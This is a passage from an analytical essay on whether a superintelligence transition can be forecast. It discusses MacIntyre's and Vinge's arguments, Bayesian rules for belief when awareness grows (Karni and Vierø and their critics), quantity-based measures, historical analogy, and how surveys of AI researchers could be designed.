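By this test, a superintelligent machine is more like the flying machine than the wheel. Good defined his ultraintelligent machine in 1965 using only the familiar ideas of a machine, intellectual activity, and being better at it than anyone alive. MacIntyre's argument therefore gives no reason to think the machine's arrival is unpredictable, though it does apply to whatever the machine might go on to invent.

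Even without describing the wheel, the Stone Age forecaster could have predicted that within ten years two people would be able to move a load that then took twenty. His friend already had the concepts needed to understand that prediction and could have checked it later by counting. But it would have covered only one use of the wheel, and neither of them would have been thinking of pottery, watermills, gears or clocks.

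MacIntyre's second argument, about mathematics, is much weaker. In 1936 the logician Alonzo Church proved that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every formula in a sufficiently rich system, whether it is provable. MacIntyre concludes that no computer program could pick out some of the theorems that mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. But Church's result only rules out a procedure that works for every formula. A forecaster only has to do better than chance on some of them, and can use evidence from outside logic, such as how many people are working on a problem. MacIntyre admits that this premise is controversial, and his argument about the wheel doesn't need it.

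He also names three sources of unpredictability that don't involve new concepts. People cannot predict decisions they have yet to make. Rivals try to guess each other's moves while hiding their own. Accidents can matter enormously, like the molehill that tripped William III's horse and led to the king's death. All three affect forecasts of AI. An executive at an AI company who gives a date for AGI is partly predicting whether the company will press ahead or hold back, and the company may not have decided yet.

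MacIntyre also lists things he considers predictable, including statistical regularities. One of these is that having more qualified scientists work on a well-defined problem makes an early solution more likely. This is the main premise of the case for the strong reading, in which an enormous increase in research effort makes progress many times faster. Someone could therefore accept everything MacIntyre wrote about the wheel and still forecast an intelligence explosion.

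MacIntyre also thinks that computers that could reflect, compete, cooperate and make decisions would be no more able than people to predict radically new concepts, because the obstacle is logical and extra intelligence doesn't remove it. An AI system might well have concepts that people lack, and so foresee what people cannot, but it could not predict its own next radical idea, just as the Stone Age forecaster could not predict the wheel.

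### Vinge's wall

Vinge came to his argument through writing fiction. He once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence, and the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* reprints Vinge's account, in which Campbell's letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In his 1993 essay, Vinge reported that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unknowable millions of years away, but their most careful extrapolations now put it in the near future.

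Forecasting might fail once machines surpass people, for the same reason that a chess player can't predict every move of a program that plays better than he does. If he could, he could make those moves himself and play as well as the program. Vinge expects machines to surpass people at everything, including science, and once they are driving progress, nobody would be able to predict what they will do next.

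But Arbital also uses chess to show how much a weaker mind can know about a stronger one. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, could not predict its moves, but they could predict that it would play to win, and they had good reason to think it would beat nearly anyone.

Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, its opponent writes down how likely he thinks each legal move is. If there are 20 legal moves and he has no idea which is coming, he can give each 5%. An imaginary second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The opponent's expectations about the next move are the same for both programs, but he expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move that looks bad should worry him more if it comes from Deep Blue than from RandomBlue, because Deep Blue's move probably has a strength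 he missed.

This kind of foresight depends on knowing the stronger mind's goal. Deep Blue's designers chose its goal, and everyone agrees on what winning at chess means. People can predict much less about a superhuman machine if nobody knows its goal. Arbital suggests that they could still recognize some of what it does. Someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could infer that it was built to carry electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for.

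A stronger mind's behavior is also easier to forecast when it can act only within a narrow domain. In Yudkowsky (2015), *Cognitive uncontainability*, a novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. An AI system that can write software, hire people and run laboratories is not confined to such a narrow domain.

Vinge made many forecasts himself. He gave dates for the singularity and expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work before it. He also expected the change to be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and thought that developments people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably happen in the next century. These forecasts are compatible with his argument because they concern timing, speed and size. But when he asked what would happen a month or two after the singularity,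 he wrote that he had "only analogies to point to".

Vinge evidently believed that people could know something about the time after the singularity. Much of his essay is about whether people can guide events, and he recommends research on joining people and computers as another path to superhuman intelligence. If people could know nothing at all about what follows the singularity, they would have no reason to prefer one way of bringing it about to another.

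Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind, and his argument is much stronger for the second. "Weak superhumanity" is a human mind that runs faster. At a million times normal speed, it would live through a thousand years in about nine hours. It could get far ahead of everyone else, but people could probably follow its reasoning if it took the time to explain. "Strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind. Vinge asked whether a thousand years of life as a dog would add up to any human insight, and evidently thought it would not. If such a mind is as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs, no explanation would help. A survey question about machines "vastly better" than humans covers both kinds, so we can't tell from the answers which one researchers expect.

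### Leaving room for what nobody has thought of

Decision theorists have a precise version of the same problem. In the standard Bayesian account of rational belief, a person divides 100% probability among a list of possibilities. When they learn that something on the list is true or false, they adjust the rest. The account has no rule for someone who discovers that the list was incomplete.

One remedy is to add a last item, "none of the above", which philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis. A person can give it a probability without knowing what it contains. But to update that probability in the normal way, they have to judge how likely the latest evidence would be if the truth were something nobody has described, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that.

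The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for what to do when a new possibility appears. The new item takes some probability from the old ones, but the old ones keep their proportions to each other. In symbols, if A and B are two incompatible possibilities that were already on the list,

P₊(A) / P₊(B) = P(A) / P(B),

where P is the person's probability before the discovery and P₊ the probability after it.

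Suppose a forecaster in 1925 asks which field will produce the most important invention of the next hundred years. She can think of three fields, and gives medicine 60%, aviation 30% and farming 10%. Later she reads about Alan Turing's idea, published in 1936, of a machine that could carry out any calculation, and realizes that computing belongs on the list. If she gives it 20%, the other three share the remaining 80%. Multiplying each of the old figures by 0.8 gives medicine 48%, aviation 24% and farming 8%, so medicine is still twice as likely as aviation. She can use this rule to shrink the old figures, but she has to choose the figure for computing some other way.

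This forecaster should not have been certain in 1925 that her list was complete. In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) treat their earlier model as unrealistic in this respect, since the people in it never expect another surprise, however many they have had. The newer model includes a "none of the above" outcome. In their example, a person chooses between two medicines, each of which may work, fail or have some long-term effect that nobody has thought of. There are 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of outcomes, but people can fully describe only 2 × 2 = 4 of them.

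The more new technologies there are, the harder it becomes to avoid surprises. If each of ten has a 5% chance of an important effect that nobody foresaw, and these chances are independent, the probability of at least one such effect is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40,

or 40%. With fifty technologies it is 92%. So a person can be almost sure that something unforeseen will happen without being able to say what it is, and while thinking that each particular surprise is unlikely. That is a rational basis for a mild version of the strongest reading, though it gives no idea of how large the surprises would be.

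Karni and Vierø also let each discovery change how much people think they don't know. As explorers mapped the Earth, fewer places remained to find, and the unknown shrank. The discovery of the structure of DNA answered old questions but opened up so many new ones that biologists could reasonably conclude they knew less of the whole than they had thought. A more modest forecaster in 1925, who had kept 20% for "none of the above", might react to Turing's idea in either way:

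| Most important invention will come from | Before | After, if the unknown shrinks | After, if the unknown grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 48% | 48% | 36% |
| Aviation | 24% | 24% | 18% |
| Farming | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Computing | not on the list | 12% | 12% |
| None of the above | 20% | 8% | 28% |

Medicine remains twice as likely as aviation in every column. In the last column, the forecaster has learned something important but is less confident about the future than before. AI researchers could be in the same position. If each advance reveals more that they hadn't considered, their long-range forecasts may not become more certain as the technology improves.

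The model also separates the probability of the unknown from people's attitude to it, which Karni and Vierø call the utility of the unknown. Two people may both give "none of the above" a 20% chance, while one looks forward to it and the other dreads it. The person who dreads it will act more cautiously, even with the same beliefs.

### Why old beliefs may not keep their proportions

The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, accept that the fixed proportions are reasonable under Karni and Vierø's assumptions, but deny that rationality always requires them. They distinguish two ways awareness can grow. Someone wondering whether tonight's foreign film will be in French or German may realize that the language could be easy or difficult, which splits the old possibilities into finer ones. Or someone who had thought only of thrillers and comedies may realize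 that the film could be a drama, which adds a possibility outside the old list. In either case, it seems natural that a person who thought German twice as likely as French should still think so.

They object that a new concept can change how a person understands the old possibilities, including how those possibilities relate to one another. They think the person is best described as replacing the whole old set of possibilities with a new one. No clear line then separates the beliefs that the discovery affects from those it leaves alone, so "keep everything else fixed" is not a usable instruction.

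Once the forecaster of 1925 understands what a computer is, she may see that it could navigate and land an aircraft but could do much less for a wheat field. She might then reasonably settle on 40% for medicine, 32% for aviation, 8% for farming and 20% for computing. Medicine is now only 1.25 times as likely as aviation. She has broken the rule because computing, besides being a new item on the list, also changes what aviation can become.

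Others have tried to repair the rule or limit its scope. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to counterexamples by the philosopher Anna Mahtani by dividing the process into two stages. A person first revises the set of possibilities and then extends beliefs to the new set. Roussos argues that nobody can properly state a rule for the second stage without a theory of the first. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out some old possibilities. Schipper (2025) shows that people with even a tiny doubt about their original probabilities can discard them for a different set when they become aware of something new. Schipper suggests that this may suit experiences that transform a person's outlook.

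The dispute bears directly on the strongest reading, that the transition is beyond present concepts. When people discover a new possibility, keeping the relative probabilities of the old ones is most plausible if the new one is separate from them all. A change in most of the concepts people use to think about work, minds and power would be the opposite case. A survey can find that researchers think AI is more likely to cure most diseases than to cause a great war, but even that comparison may not hold after such a change.

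### Measures that need no new concepts

The simplest way around the problem is to forecast a quantity. Nobody can list every future invention, but a few ranges can cover every value a quantity might take. Annual growth, for example, will be below 2%, from 2% to 30%, or above 30%, whatever people discover. A doctor in 1800 who knew nothing about bacteria could have understood the prediction that people would one day live to 80 on average.

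Energy use is another candidate. Physicists can measure it without knowing what the energy is for, just as they could measure the current in the cables of the alien machine. Energy use that grows by 2.3% a year rises about tenfold in a century. To rise tenfold in a decade, it would have to grow by 26% a year.

Measures of how much richer people have become can leave out changes more important than those they record. In 1924, US President Calvin Coolidge's 16-year-old son got a blister while playing tennis and died of the resulting infection. No amount of money could have bought him penicillin, which had not yet been discovered. Penicillin therefore had no price in 1924, and statisticians have to compare prices to estimate how many times richer people are today.

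Some enormous changes hardly show up in statistics. Luther's doctrine helped to split the Western church and redraw the politics of Europe, but someone who had only sixteenth-century figures for output and life expectancy would not guess what had happened. Statistics can also show a huge change in something familiar, as they would if the world made thirty times as much steel. A very high number is therefore good evidence for the strong reading of the transition claim, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the strongest reading.

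### Comparison with the past

Vinge fell back on historical analogy, and survey designers use it too when they ask whether AI will matter as much as electricity or the rise of humans. Analogy lets people say how large a change they expect without describing what will happen. But there are very few events on the largest scale to compare AI with, and people know them only in hindsight.

MacIntyre uses a board game of the Battle of Gettysburg to show why hindsight matters. An ordinary player can win on the Confederate side, although Robert E. Lee, a far better general, lost the real battle. The player knows from the start which units will take part, how long the battle will last and where the edge of the battlefield is, whereas Lee did not know that he was about to fight the Battle of Gettysburg. Nobody in 1780 knew that they were living through the Industrial Revolution either. Historians later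 decided when it began and which events belonged to it, but forecasters who compare AI with it cannot yet know those things about AI.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, presents a thought experiment in which the century from 1925 to 2025 happens in ten years. The events are already familiar to us, and only their speed changes. In this version, about 200 days pass between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Thirty former colonies become independent states and write constitutions within a year.

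The danger in the story comes from people thinking no faster than before. In its version of the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". MacAskill and Moorhouse also offer a version in which technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

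People can draw this conclusion without knowing what the inventions are. A government that expects to face ten times as many important decisions a year can see that its procedures will be too slow, even if it has no idea what the decisions will be about. The thought experiment is therefore a good reason to think that people can prepare for a change they can't picture.

It also shows how much a well-read person in 1925 would have missed. That person could easily have described a nonstop flight across the Pacific, since airplanes existed, or a voyage to the moon, which Verne had already written about. But the decade would also contain the theory of computation, Gödel's incompleteness theorems, the structure of DNA and genetic engineering. A forecaster could have been right about the size of the change and still wrong about most of its content.

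The weak point is the unit, "a century of progress," which means as much as the world would achieve in a hundred years at the recent rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that making that much progress in a decade would take a roughly 600-fold increase in research effort over the decade, or close to a doubling every year. A ten-million-fold increase, they estimate, would produce a little over three centuries' worth. That is about 17,000 times as much effort for about three times as much progress, because their model assumes that discoveries become harder to find and that researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. They think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not if AI development continues without an agreement to slow it.

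Using the unit also implies that all fields advance together, which MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect. Uneven progress might produce a world with the mathematics of 2125 and hospitals not much better than today's. No past decade or century has looked like that, so replaying history can give an idea of the pace but not of what such a world would be like. Their own list of future dangers includes drone swarms, nanotechnology and "technologies we haven't yet concretely anticipated", the last of which is effectively a catch-all hypothesis.

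### What a questionnaire can find out

Survey writers can only ask about what they can describe. They can ask whether progress will be ten times faster, or whether AI will matter as much as the rise of humans, because these are questions about speed and size. Two respondents who choose "the rise of humans" are counted as giving the same answer, even if one pictures cities on Mars run by robots and the other pictures nothing and only has a sense that the change will be vast.

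Agreement among researchers that they don't know what AI will lead to in the long run would be little evidence of a transition. In 1925, every thoughtful person could have correctly agreed that the world of 2025 would contain things nobody could picture, without expecting any break in history. A skeptic who thinks AI will have modest effects can say the same about 2125. Not knowing the outcome is no reason to expect a large change, because someone who is really ignorant of it should find it hard to rule out either a small change or a large one.

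Researchers can still ask forecasters about changes that nobody can yet describe. Karni and Vierø argue that people can have meaningful preferences only about bets that someone can eventually settle, and they show that a bet on the unknown can meet this condition. For example, a person can promise today to hand over "whatever new thing turns up", if anything does. The organizers of a forecasting panel could likewise publish a list of fifty possible effects of AI and ask each member for the probability that a panel of historians in 2040 will choose an effect not on the list as the most important. The historians could settle the question without anyone having to describe that effect in advance.

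Experts would probably underestimate the chance of a change that present concepts do not cover. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, with several major causes left out. People hardly raised their estimate for "all other problems" to account for the missing causes. AI experts may make the same mistake when given a long and impressive list of AI's possible effects.

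To find out whether researchers agree on what the transition would bring, a survey could ask them to describe in their own words the world thirty years after machines surpass people at everything. Conitzer could tell that members of his working group had different futures in mind because they made suggestions in their own words. A yes-or-no question about whether self-improving AI would transform the world might not have revealed the difference.
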